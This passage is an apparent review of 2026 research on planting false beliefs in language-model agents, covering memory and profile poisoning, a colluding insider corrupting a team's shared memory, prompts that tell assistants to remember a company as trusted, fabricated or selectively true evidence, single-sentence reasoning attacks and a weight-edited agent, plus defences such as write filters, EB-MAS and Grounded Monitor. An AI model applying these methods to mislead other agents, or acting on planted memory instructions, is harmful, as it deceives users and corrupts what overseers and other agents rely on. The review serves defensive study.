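Both variants require access to the software around the agent, though not to the model's weights. The researchers imagine the attack coming from a malicious platform operator, a compromised program between the model and its users, or a contractor who configures the agents. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier memory attacks as impractical because they assume direct access to an agent or its memory, and the objection applies here too. Someone who can edit an agent's profile could just tell it to favour its own group, although an inspector may find a false statement about the situation harder to recognise as an attack.

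The defence in the last row of the table is a filter that reads text before the software saves it to the profile or memory. The filter replaces any unverified claim about who the agent is dealing with with a note that the agent cannot check the claim and will follow the labels in the task. The researchers also propose keeping facts about identity in protected fields, which the software would check at the start of each episode and restore if they had changed.

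The filter removed the bias in a small test, but the attacker did not try to evade it. It also protects only this one belief, so a false note that a supplier has gone bankrupt would get through. Because the filter has the agent trust the task's labels, an attacker who can change those labels would not need to poison the agent's profile or memory.

### How text gets into memory and why it lasts

Most attackers can't edit an agent's memory directly, but they may be able to get the agent to do it for them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways this can happen.

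1. The agent reads a text that tells it to remember something, and complies.
2. The agent has standing instructions to save anything important, and it judges a planted claim to be important.
3. The conversation gets too long, so the agent summarises it into memory. The summary can mix what the user wrote with what a web page claimed, and a claim that appears several times is more likely to survive.
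4. The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any step that the attacker slipped in. If the agent refines its procedures as it uses them, each run without an error makes the bad step look better tested.

In all four cases the agent can lose track of where a claim came from. A claim on an unfamiliar website gives the agent some reason for doubt, but when the agent reads the same claim in its own notes a week later, it looks like something the agent has already established or its user told it.

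Dash and colleagues tested such attacks on two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. They first checked whether the attacker's content had reached the agent's memory. Where it had, they started a new session, asked a related question and checked whether the agent's response reflected the content. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish:

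| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | Then used | Overall | HERMES: stored | Then used | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Repeated claim, saved in a summary | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| False fact without any instruction | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |

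The attack in the last row comes closest to planting a belief. With the same model, it worked in about one in 200 attempts on OpenClaw and more than one in four on HERMES. HERMES saves information more readily and puts its stored notes into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw checks its memory only when the agent decides to search it. The features that make HERMES vulnerable are also meant to make it more useful on long projects. The rates may not carry over to real use, because in the email, Slack and web-browsing cases the researchers pasted the attacker's text next to the user's request instead of letting the agent find it.

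Existing filters against malicious instructions help only partly. The best one that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable commands or suspicious patterns, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary information. For example, a false statement about a company's Wi-Fi policy looks normal to a reader who doesn't know the real policy.

A planted note can do harm only if the agent later retrieves it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured how often this happens with notes meant to influence an agent's actions. Agents retrieved the note in 94% to 98% of cases when the later task was related to the attacker's goal, compared with 13% to 18% when it was not. After retrieving the note in a related task, agents used it at rates ranging from 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 89% for Gemini 3.1. An attacker therefore does best with a note about a subject the user often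 asks about.

The claim can also outlast the original note. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added the attacker's text to a single tool result and followed it through sequences of up to 60 tasks. They distinguish persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original note, from propagation, in which the agent acts on the note and stores a record of what it did. For example, an agent may read in an email that its user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. After it has sent a few, its memory may contain several records of doing so, and deleting the original note no longer solves the problem. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable. Tailoring the attacker's text to a particular system made the attack about 2% to 31% more successful.

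False beliefs can also persist because of material outside an agent's private memory. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent promoted invented claims to five others, which could talk, take notes and search a simulated web. The promoter stopped communicating halfway through, but the share of agents accepting the claims changed by less than one percentage point over the remaining rounds. Its articles were still online, and they seem to be the main reason the claims persisted. In a separate comparison, with the promoter active throughout, agents that could only search the web accepted the claims 85.0% of the time, and adding private memory raised this to 86.0%. With private memory alone, acceptance was 6.6%, but those agents had received no messages or articles to remember. The experiment therefore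 doesn't show how long agents' notes would have sustained the claims if someone had deleted the articles.

### Poisoning a team's record of its successes

Some teams of agents share a memory, where the software saves discussions that solved a problem. It shows them to the agents when a similar problem comes up. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) studied an attacker who controls one member of such a team. The attacker can take part in discussions through this agent but cannot edit the memory. They know a question the team will face later and want the team to give a particular wrong answer.

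During an earlier task on a similar subject, the insider gives a correct answer, then describes the later question, makes a false claim about it, and says to apply the claim only to that question. This restriction stops the false claim from disrupting the current task. The team gets the right answer, so the software saves the entire discussion, including the false claim, as a success.

Ahn and Chang tested this on teams of three GPT-5.4 nano agents, which debated for two rounds and then voted. Ten tasks preceded each target question, and the insider could plant its remark in three of them. The table shows how often the team switched to the insider's answer on questions that the team got right without an attack. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests reasoning; TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; and MedMCQA, which draws on medical entrance exams.

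| What the insider does | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the claim in the final discussion, with a clean memory | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| Plants the claim in memory and is absent later | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Plants the claim, then draws attention to it | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

The other agents mostly rejected the claim when a colleague made it, but often accepted it when they found it in their records. Ahn and Chang also examined the probabilities that a second model, Gemma 4 31B, assigned to its answers. Agents with a poisoned memory gave the false answer an average probability of 0.61 before the insider had spoken, compared with only 0.03 for agents without one after the insider had argued for it.

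Ahn and Chang conclude that the team's past success makes the claim more credible. The prompt encourages this, because the agents read in it that the software kept each record after a verified success. The team's final answer was verified, but not every remark in the discussion was. Repetition may also contribute, since the agents could see up to three records containing the claim.

The advantage of stored claims depends on the type of memory. When Ahn and Chang repeated the experiment with G-Memory, which organises past discussions and extracts general lessons from them, the full attack succeeded on 22% to 40% of questions. On TruthfulQA, an insider who only argued for the claim succeeded more often (25.3%) than a poisoned memory without the insider (13.9%).

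Some of the deceived agents still knew the right answer. One correctly calculated a price of $4,210.78 but chose $4,738.42 because the record seemed to cover this case, and it treated the record as a rule that overrode its own calculation. By the definition of belief used here, the agent is only weakly committed to the false answer, and it might well give the correct one if asked in a setting without the shared memory.

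A separate auditor model that read the discussions afterwards flagged some of the attacks. If every flagged attack counts as a failure, the success rate falls from 79.5% to 45.8% on TruthfulQA, but only from 79.1% to 67.2% on MedMCQA. The auditor flagged the planting stage in 3.0% of the medical cases, probably because it did not detect that the medical claims were false. The attacker's main difficulty is that, outside an experiment, an insider would rarely know exactly which question is coming.

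### Attempts and effects in real products

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant favourable notes in the memories of people's AI assistants. Clicking a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary of the page, which also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools let any website add such a button. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and all were real businesses promoting themselves.

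These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or how many recommendations changed as a result. Its story about a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Microsoft also writes that how well the requests worked varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

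The evidence of effects comes from controlled tests. *Hidden in Memory* reports attempts to plant a memory in the public versions of two assistants, which succeeded in 24 of 25 cases with ChatGPT-5.4 and 24 of 25 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This shows that the products could store such notes in spring 2026. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) suggests that the notes would affect an assistant's answers. In its tests, stored notes about which news outlets a user prefers changed the sources that agents cited, while a note about houseplants had no detectable effect on any of the six models. Those notes recorded a user's preferences rather than a company's claim to be trustworthy, but an assistant may treat the two alike once both are in its memory. It remains unknown how often one of the buttons changes what an assistant tells a real user.

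### Checking each change of belief

These attacks would be easier to stop if the software recorded why an agent believes each claim. Dash and colleagues recommend tracking the source of every stored note, and Li and colleagues have designed a system to do this, EB-MAS (Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System). For each claim, it records how strongly the agent is committed to it, how uncertain it is, what evidence supports it, how reliable the source is, and how vulnerable the claim is to manipulation.

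When a message arrives, a language model works out how it would change the agent's beliefs. The software then checks the evidence and accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for further checks or rejects it. It traces every source to its origin, so five messages that repeat one web page count as one piece of evidence. It also keeps a history of changes, which shows when many small ones have added up to more confidence than the evidence justifies.

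The largest change that the system allows at once is

η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Here Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the claim, and r measures pressure in the message, such as urgency or unsupported repetition. All three lie between 0 and 1, and η is a constant. With η = 1 and u = 0.5, a well-supported claim with Q = 0.9 and r = 0.1 can change the agent's commitment by up to 0.405, while a high-pressure message with Q = 0.3 and r = 0.8 can change it by at most 0.03. If Q is below a set minimum, the system does not store the change.

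Oddly, this formula lets an agent change its mind less when it is more uncertain. Normally the opposite makes sense, because a person who knows little about a subject should learn a lot from good evidence. The rule makes an agent that knows little harder to fool, but it also slows its learning.

Such a system should catch the insider's remark in the shared memory, however successful the team had been, because it would trace the false claim to one agent with no supporting evidence. It would probably do less against the "Summarize with AI" buttons. Their request reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so the log would show the user as the source unless the software also recorded that the text came from a link.

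Li and colleagues tested a prototype of EB-MAS on a GPT-4o mini agent that received updates over four rounds. The attacks used seemingly separate sources with a single origin, constant repetition, trusted sources whose claims gradually shifted, and small steps that built up too much confidence. Without a defence, 74 of 240 harmful updates got through. A list of trusted sources reduced this to 24, and EB-MAS reduced it to zero without blocking any of the 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved. When the researchers removed the checks on shared origins and accumulated changes, the number returned to 74. The results are encouraging, but the attacks closely match the weaknesses that the two checks address.

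In another test, EB-MAS stopped all 400 attacks, which involved tools and untrusted memory notes. A simple list of trusted tools also stopped them all, and the unprotected agent chose the attacker's tool in only 6.5% of cases. EB-MAS also limits manipulation in the paper's simulations, but these depend on probabilities that the researchers assumed.

Li and colleagues leave forged source information and direct corruption of stored memory for future tests. The Belief Poisoning Attack corrupts stored memory. The attacker edits the agent's profile or reflections before they are stored, so a system that examines only incoming messages would miss the false sentence.

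## Misleading evidence placed where the agent will read it

An attacker who can't reach an agent's profile or memory may still be able to publish something the agent will find. In 2026, an investigation found that paid services had published many promotional articles online about a smart wristband that does not exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice, according to Yu and colleagues, who use the case to motivate their experiments.

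An article like this contains no instructions, so filters that search for hidden commands have nothing to detect. The attacker can invent the evidence, as the wristband's promoters did, or select true statements that suggest a false conclusion. A compromised agent can also supply misleading evidence in conversation.

### Fabricated evidence that is hard to refute

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, studied invented evidence with a procedure called MisBelief. GPT-4.1 first turns a genuine news article into a false claim. Easy claims contradict known facts outright, medium ones mix true and false details, and hard ones stay close to the article but change its conclusion through a small distortion or omission. GPT-4.1 then plays three roles.

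1. A planner drafts several pieces of evidence for the claim, such as expert statements or leaked reports.
2. A reviewer looks for conflicts with well-known facts.
3. A refiner rewrites the evidence to remove these conflicts while keeping the misleading point.

The last two steps repeat for several rounds. The evidence remains as misleading as before, but it gradually loses the mistakes that would let a reader refute it. The model under test then reads the claim with the evidence and rates the claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). These are the average scores for the 1,600 hard claims:

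| Model | Claim alone | First draft of evidence | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-Turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-Turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

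The first draft had little effect and made three of the models slightly more sceptical. One round of revision moved every model past 3, the midpoint of the scale. The models were harder to convince of the easy claims, which still averaged between 2.37 and 3.18 after three rounds, so a model's own knowledge still gives it some protection.

Wan and colleagues also tried the method on real misinformation from 16 existing datasets. GPT-5's average score was 1.65 for the claims alone and 1.83 with the first draft of evidence. The score then rose to 2.80, 2.97, 3.02, 3.07 and 3.14 over five rounds. GPT-3.5 Turbo finished at 3.40, Qwen2.5 72B at 3.20 and Qwen-Turbo at 3.12. On average, the four models' scores rose by 87.3%.

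This percentage overstates the effect because the scale starts at 1. A model that moves from 1 to 2 has "doubled" its belief but still disbelieves the claim. The final averages are close to the midpoint, but the models weren't necessarily unsure. GPT-5's scores had a standard deviation of 1.44, which is large on a five-point scale, so it probably accepted some claims and rejected others.

The misleading evidence also changed the models' advice. Wan and colleagues asked 800 questions, such as whether the user needs to get vaccinated, with and without the evidence. GPT-5 changed its suggestion in 29% of cases and Qwen2.5 72B in 37.6%. In the paper's introduction, they describe all of GPT-5's changes as moves from cautious to riskier advice, but in the results section they report only that such moves were frequent.

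Fact-checking is unlikely to stop this kind of evidence, since the reviewer has already removed whatever a fact-checker would notice. Wan and colleagues propose examining intent instead, using a defence called Deceptive Intent Shielding. A second model describes what the evidence seems designed to make readers believe, and the software places this description before the evidence as a warning. GPT-5's average score for hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, but GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence. With warnings from Qwen2.5 72B, the score fell only to 3.51.

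It is also doubtful that the defence detects deception. To show that models can recognise the intent behind the evidence, the researchers had GPT-5 classify whether each piece supported the claim. It found that about 99% of the pieces did, but honest evidence also supports a claim. The reported scores cover only false claims, so they do not rule out that the warning makes a model equally suspicious of true claims with good evidence.

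### Adding an instruction to the evidence

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined fabricated evidence with a hidden instruction in *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*. Their attack, called Ghostwriter, uses a small model to rewrite a viewpoint so that it resembles research, with invented statistics and case studies. A template then instructs the target model to adopt the viewpoint when a user's question relates to it and to answer normally otherwise.

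A judge model scored how strongly the answers supported the attacker's viewpoint, from 1 to 10. GPT-4o's average rose from 1.88 to 7.50. In a smaller test with 33 viewpoints, GPT-5.4 averaged 7.15 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 7.00, and a better rewriting model raised these scores to 8.42 and 8.49. Nearly all of the newer models' resistance came from filters that blocked the input before the model could answer, and the models still endorsed the viewpoint when the input wasn't blocked.

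Both the disguise and the template matter to the attack. Models often refused to support the viewpoint when it wasn't disguised. When they received the disguised text as ordinary context without the template, they tended to treat it as something to quote. Ghostwriter's results therefore don't show how well evidence works by itself.

Text that fools a model while it answers can look suspicious to that model afterwards. GPT-5.4 flagged 93% of GPT-4o's manipulated answers as unsafe, and 11% of the normal ones. A smaller safety model with a policy written for this attack caught 80.5% of the manipulated answers and wrongly flagged only 1.4% of the normal ones.

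### True statements that suggest a falsehood

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, studied an attacker who uses no false evidence at all. Let G* be the true state of the world, E the fragments of evidence that an agent reads, H_f a false hypothesis and H_r the true alternative. The attack has to meet two conditions:

- Local truth: every fragment e agrees with the facts, so P(e | G*) = 1.
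- Global lie: given all the fragments, the agent finds the false hypothesis more probable than the true one, so P(H_f | E) > P(H_r | E).

One of the paper's cases is the 2015 attack on the offices of the magazine Charlie Hebdo, where the false hypothesis is that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim. Suppose a reader initially gives this a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25 (all the probabilities here are invented). One true post places Merabet near the scene when the attack began. The reader thinks such a post has a probability of 0.9 if he was the first victim and 0.3 if he was not, so the odds triple. A second true post is an early report of his death, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, which would double the odds. If the reader treats the two posts as independent evidence, the odds become 0.25 × 3 × 2 = 1.5, so the false hypothesis now has a probability of 60%.

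The attacker has left out a third true report, that the gunmen shot Merabet during their escape. If this report has a probability of 0.02 under the false hypothesis and 0.5 under the true one, including it divides the odds of the false hypothesis by 25 and lowers its probability to about 6%.

Even without the third report, the reader could avoid the mistake by considering why these two posts appeared together. An attacker would have looked for suggestive posts whether or not Merabet was the first victim. If the attacker could have found some either way, the posts are no evidence for either hypothesis, and the probability should stay at 20%.

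The definitions also require the true hypothesis to leave out some details. If H_r described everything in G*, every fragment would have probability 1 under it, so no set of true fragments could favour H_f.

Hu, Huang and colleagues automated the attack with three agents. A writer selects true material from Twitter posts about an event and drafts a narrative that hints at a rumour. An editor splits the narrative into short posts and arranges them. A director checks the posts against the sources, estimates how convincing they are and asks for revisions. The director is a language model, so the guarantee that every post is true depends on its checking. Fake accounts then publish the posts in a simulated feed, without presenting the rumour as an established fact.

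The model under attack first summarised the feed without being given the rumour, then judged whether the feed supported the rumour. In the Charlie Hebdo case, one model reported a confidence of 0.92 in its summary and then accepted that Merabet was the first victim. In a case about a siege at a Sydney café, a post mentioned 13 people, and the model took this to be the number of hostages.

Across six news events, eight proprietary models accepted the rumours 74.4% of the time on average, and six open-weight models did so 70.6% of the time (although the six published rates average 70.3%). These figures don't subtract how often the models would have accepted the rumours after reading ordinary posts about the same events.

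Selecting and writing the posts seems to matter more than ordering them. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the success rate was 77.0% with all three agents, 69.7% without the editor, 63.5% without the director's feedback, and 26.8% with one agent doing everything from a single prompt. The editor's ordering still raised the success rate, although order makes no difference in the Bayesian calculation above, since multiplying the same ratios in another order gives the same result. A model that changes its answer when someone rearranges the posts is either reading the order as a timeline or making a mistake.

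Further review helped little. The researchers had five copies of a model read the same feed, then either took a majority vote or gave the copies' reports and the original posts to a judge model. More than half of the rumours still passed with each method. The copies had no independent evidence, so their agreement added little. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model that accepted 76.8% of the rumours when the researchers attacked it directly.

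### Influence and support

A follow-up from November 2026, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues), repeats the main figures and adds new experiments. It gives the number of rumours (1,090) and separate results for the two kinds of review. Majority voting let through between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models, and the judge let through between 57.7% and 69.5%. The main figures come from the same 14 models and six events, so they aren't a replication.

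In the new experiments, the researchers showed a model one post at a time and recorded how much each post changed the model's estimate of the probability that the rumour was true. Removing the most influential post from the full feed changed the model's verdict from true to false in 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random.

Looking for feeds in which a few posts have an unusually strong effect doesn't work as a way to detect attacks, because a post can also have a large influence when it is good evidence. Hu, He and colleagues built artificial worlds in which they knew every fact, and wrote some narratives that did establish their conclusions. The models' responses to individual posts varied about as much for these valid narratives as for misleading ones, and sometimes more.

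Their proposed defence, Grounded Monitor, therefore looks for direct support. A language model labels each post by whether, if accurate, it would establish the rumour, make it plausible, count against it or have no bearing on it. If many posts promote the rumour but none would establish it, the monitor warns the agent. For example, posts about delayed flights and crowded terminals can suggest that an airport has closed, but only something like an official notice would establish it.

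The monitor flagged 91.1% of the attack feeds and 4.4% of feeds that listed posts about the same events in date order. It did worse on true claims promoted in the same way as the rumours, finding direct support for only 38.8% of them, partly because it can't combine several posts into one argument.

With the monitor, four models made correct decisions 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points more often with the original names and 5.6 to 13.7 points more often with invented ones. But the test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as correct for a rumour, so an agent that never accepted a claim would have scored 66.4%. The monitored models scored 68.3% to 76.8% with invented names and less with the original ones. Some of the improvement may also come simply from the option to answer "uncertain", which the unmonitored agents didn't have.

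### One added sentence

The attacks described so far need several pieces of evidence or a carefully written narrative. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (October 2026), Hu, Sun and colleagues tried to change a model's answer with a single sentence that follows from evidence the model already had. They used medical questions about research abstracts, and code with or without a security flaw.

The attacker, GPT-5.6 Luna, lists the steps that lead from the evidence to the correct answer. It picks an important step with a visible weakness, then writes a sentence that casts doubt on that step without stating the wrong answer. In one example, a program displays log files on a web page and has a flaw that lets an attacker insert malicious HTML. GPT-5.6 Luna added a note correctly stating that the program never writes past the end of a certain block of memory. This is irrelevant to the HTML flaw, but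 the target model switched its answer from "vulnerable" to "safe" with a confidence of 0.98.

A simple model in the paper explains how one step can be enough. Suppose that the correct answer leads its rival by a margin γ, and that one step contributes d to this lead. If the sentence weakens the step by a fraction t, the lead becomes

γ − d × t

If the lead is γ = 0.3 and the step contributes d = 0.8, a sentence that weakens the step by 40% removes 0.32 and reverses the answer. If the lead is 0.7, the same sentence leaves the answer unchanged. This calculation assumes that the steps contribute separately and their effects add up, which may not be true of real models.

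The researchers tested 18 models on the questions that each had answered correctly. The attacker could try up to ten sentences, one at a time, and counted as successful if any of them changed the answer. On this measure it succeeded against proprietary models 54.9% of the time and against open-weight models 80.0% of the time. The success rates for the first sentence were much lower:

| Models | Medicine, first sentence | Medicine, best of ten | Code, first sentence | Code, best of ten |
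|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 18.6% | 57.8% | 24.1% | 51.9% |
| Open-weight | 25.8% | 66.8% | 60.4% | 93.1% |

Over ten attempts, an unstable model may also change its answer for reasons unrelated to the attack. Half of the programs were vulnerable, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The open-weight models averaged 54.4% accuracy before the attack. A model that guessed afresh each time would give at least one wrong answer in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. The 93.1% for code may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the power of the attack.

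The evidence is better for GPT-5.6 Luna, which the researchers also tested with two kinds of control sentence. With three attempts each, the real attack succeeded 22.0 percentage points more often than sentences about an unimportant step, and 26.5 points more often than neutral restatements of the evidence. An attacker can also succeed without testing sentences on the target. When Luna had to choose one sentence in advance, its choice changed 26.8% of the medical answers and 20.5% of the code answers given by GPT-5.6 Terra.

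Checking whether the added sentence is true doesn't help much. In an audit of the successful attacks on Luna, 83.1% of the medical sentences and 90.9% of the code sentences were supported by the source and were not identified as the added text. Luna also did the auditing, so an independent checker might do better or worse. Debate between three models that had all read the added sentence raised the share of wrong team answers from 50.0% to 59.5%.

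### Persuasion over several turns

An attacker who talks to the agent directly can keep arguing. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six models on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hateful language. GPT-4o wrote arguments for the wrong answer, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each of four messages, the researchers asked the original question again but kept this check out of the conversation history.

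GPT-4o mini, one of the more resistant models, withstood 84.0% of the attempts on general knowledge and 88.2% on hateful language, but only 42.9% on medicine. Llama 3.2 3B withstood fewer than 5% in every subject, and 82.5% of its changes came immediately after the first message. A single-message test would therefore measure Llama's vulnerability fairly well, but underestimate that of models that change gradually over several messages.

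Asking models to state their confidence made them give in sooner. Training on examples of successful persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's resistance to 98.6% and Mistral 7B's from 35.7% to 79.3%, but the Llama models stayed below 14%.

### Whether reasoning makes models easier to mislead

Both *The Facade of Truth* and *Lying with Truths* conclude that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable. The idea is that a model trained to reason looks for a coherent explanation of what it has read, and may fill gaps in the evidence with its own connections. The evidence differs depending on whether "stronger reasoning" means that a model works through a problem before it answers, that its developers trained it to do so, or that it is more capable in general.

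The cleanest test of the first meaning is Wan and colleagues' comparison of Qwen-Turbo with reasoning on and off. Its scores for hard claims were almost the same in both modes before it was shown the evidence, but after three rounds they were 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. Across all three levels of difficulty, reasoning raised the final scores by 23.1%, which is substantial but comes from one model. Hu, Huang and colleagues found smaller increases, of 3.1 and 4.7 percentage points, when they told two models to reason step by step about the Charlie Hebdo rumours.

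Researchers have compared ordinary models with reasoning models of the same size to study the effect of training. The DeepSeek-R1 models in this table are Qwen models that developers trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. Each cell gives the attack's success rate for the ordinary model, then for the reasoning model. Rates for the one-sentence attack are for the best of ten attempts.

| Models compared | True fragments | One sentence, medicine | One sentence, code |
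|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 67.1%, 79.2% | 68.4%, 93.7% | 92.4%, 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, 14B | 71.9%, 76.8% | 49.8%, 70.6% | 90.0%, 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, 32B | not tested | 48.7%, 76.7% | 97.2%, 99.3% |
| Phi-4-mini and its reasoning version | not tested | 58.2%, 80.5% | 99.4%, 91.7% |
| Phi-4 and its reasoning version | not tested | 58.3%, 63.4% | 89.1%, 80.4% |

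The reasoning models did worse in every comparison except the one between the two Phi models on code. However, the paired models also differ in other parts of their training, and the guessing problem described above affects the code results.

The claim is wrong if it means that more capable models are easier to mislead. In *Lying with Truths*, the attack's success rate fell from 85.5% for GPT-4.1 nano to 72.7% for GPT-4.1 mini and 65.9% for the full GPT-4.1. It also fell across three generations of Claude Haiku, from 91.5% to 76.7% to 42.4%. The paper attributes these declines to safety measures in proprietary models but doesn't test that explanation. The follow-up concludes only that asking for more reasoning did not prevent the errors.

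GPT-5 started with a lower score than GPT-3.5 Turbo and also finished lower at all three levels of difficulty. Wan and colleagues still present it as evidence that capability doesn't help, because its score rose by 119.6% on average. They make a similar argument about size because Qwen2.5 72B finished 4.8% higher than the 32B version. But the larger model was already more credulous before it saw any evidence, and on hard claims the evidence changed its score by 1.29 points, compared with 1.79 for the smaller model.

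Model size had no consistent effect on resistance to persuasion over several turns either. The larger Llama model resisted better than the smaller one in all three subjects. Qwen2.5 72B did slightly better than the 7B version on general knowledge, but much worse on medicine (17.2% against 28.8%) and hateful language (19.6% against 61.1%).

Newer models are still vulnerable, with no steady trend. In the one-sentence attack on medical questions, the best-of-ten success rate was 52.1% for GPT-4.1, 63.6% for GPT-5.4 and 47.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The same models' rates on code were 82.8%, 36.6% and 42.9%. Ghostwriter worked for nearly every viewpoint that Yang, Liu and colleagues tested on the reasoning models Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, so reasoning offered little protection against that attack. Reasoning before answering probably makes some models more receptive to misleading evidence,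 but greater capability has no consistent effect.

### When changing the answer is a mistake

In most of these experiments, the model can't look anything up and has only a claim, some evidence and whatever it remembers. How far it should revise its belief depends partly on how often such evidence is fake, which it can't tell from the text.

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and credible evidence turns up for 60% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Someone who sees such evidence should raise their estimate to 57%. If attackers produce equally credible evidence for half of all false claims, the estimate should be only 12%. A model that trusts its sources may therefore reason well when no one is planting evidence but badly when attackers are.

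By this standard, some of the change in MisBelief is reasonable. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible, and the prompt asked the model to rate each claim in light of the evidence. The changes in advice are harder to defend, because even if a new report makes a claim likely, waiting for confirmation can be the best advice when a mistake would do serious harm.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, tested agents whose only outside source was a search tool that the attacker had tampered with. Without an attack, five models from 2024 reached the wrong verdict on 7.9% of claims. With one poisoned passage among ten, they were wrong 40.2% of the time when they gave a verdict. Three poisoned passages raised this to 55.8%, and five to 57.9%. Most of the increase came with the first poisoned passage, and relying so heavily on one passage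 is hard to justify if the other nine contained anything relevant.

The style of the passages also mattered. Neutral news writing misled the agents in 54.8% of cases, formal academic writing in 42.4% and hedged rumours in 36.9%. In a separate test, agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims with cautious wording such as "results suggest", compared with 6.8% of the same claims with confident wording. An attacker could therefore make agents more likely to reject a true claim by making it sound tentative. Some of the agents' doubt may be fair, since caution can be a sign of weak evidence. But cautious wording helped only slightly with false claims, where agents were wrong 43.1% of the time, compared with 45.7% with confident wording.

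When the fragments are true, the usual mistake is overconfidence. Two posts that place Merabet near the scene and report his death don't show who died first. Accepting the conclusion doesn't always mean holding a false belief, however, because the test includes unverified rumours as well as false ones. One example in the follow-up is the claim that the gunman in the 2014 Ottawa shooting was a convert to Islam. The draft narrative mentions reports of a conversion, and later news coverage described him as a convert.

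The one-sentence attack gives the clearest cases of error. The added sentence is supposed to follow from evidence the model already has, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from it. Some of the medical cases are still debatable, since "maybe" is a possible answer and a reminder of a study's limitations could lead a reasonable person to choose it.

In all of these experiments the misleading text is still in front of the model when it answers, so they don't test whether the false belief lasts. The model also has few ways to check what it reads. An agent with a search tool could look for sources the attacker doesn't control, but the wristband's promoters had planted misleading text on the web too.

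## Preference training and fact editing of one agent before deployment

An attacker who owns one of the agents in a group can change its weights before it joins, so that it recalls a falsehood in the same way as anything else it learned in training. The attacker then doesn't need to plant documents or edit any agent's memory. Ju and colleagues (2024) built such an agent in two stages, using DPO to make it argue at length and ROME to change one fact that it recalls.

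### What the attacker controls

In this scenario, outside developers, including the attacker, deploy agents that talk to each other on a hosting platform. The platform writes every agent's prompt, which only assigns a role and asks the agent to discuss a topic. The attacker therefore can't tell its agent to lie, or to defend a claim as Abedini and colleagues' stubborn agent did. For the attack to work, the agent has to state the falsehood because it recalls it. The platform then has no suspicious instruction to find.

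The attacker wants the agent to behave normally otherwise, so that nobody removes it. They also want the other agents to repeat the claim and keep it in any chat histories they store.

The experiment gives this attacker a large advantage, because the platform always asks the agents to discuss the fact that the attacker has changed. By default, the compromised agent also speaks first. On a real platform the subject might never come up, so the results show how well a falsehood spreads once agents are discussing the subject.

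### Training the agent to argue

To make the preference pairs for DPO, the researchers gave the model questions drawn from Wikipedia, each with two prompts. One prompt asked for a long answer full of evidence and the other for a short answer, and the long answer was always preferred. The paper mentions 1,000 pairs in describing the method but 10,000 pieces of knowledge in describing the experiments, so the size of the training set is unclear.

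The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each of the model's weight matrices alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

ΔW = ABᵀ

The researchers chose a rank of 16, so for a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, they train 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The attack therefore takes little compute and is limited in how much of the model it can disturb. The training answers also come from the model itself, so they don't teach it anyone else's style.

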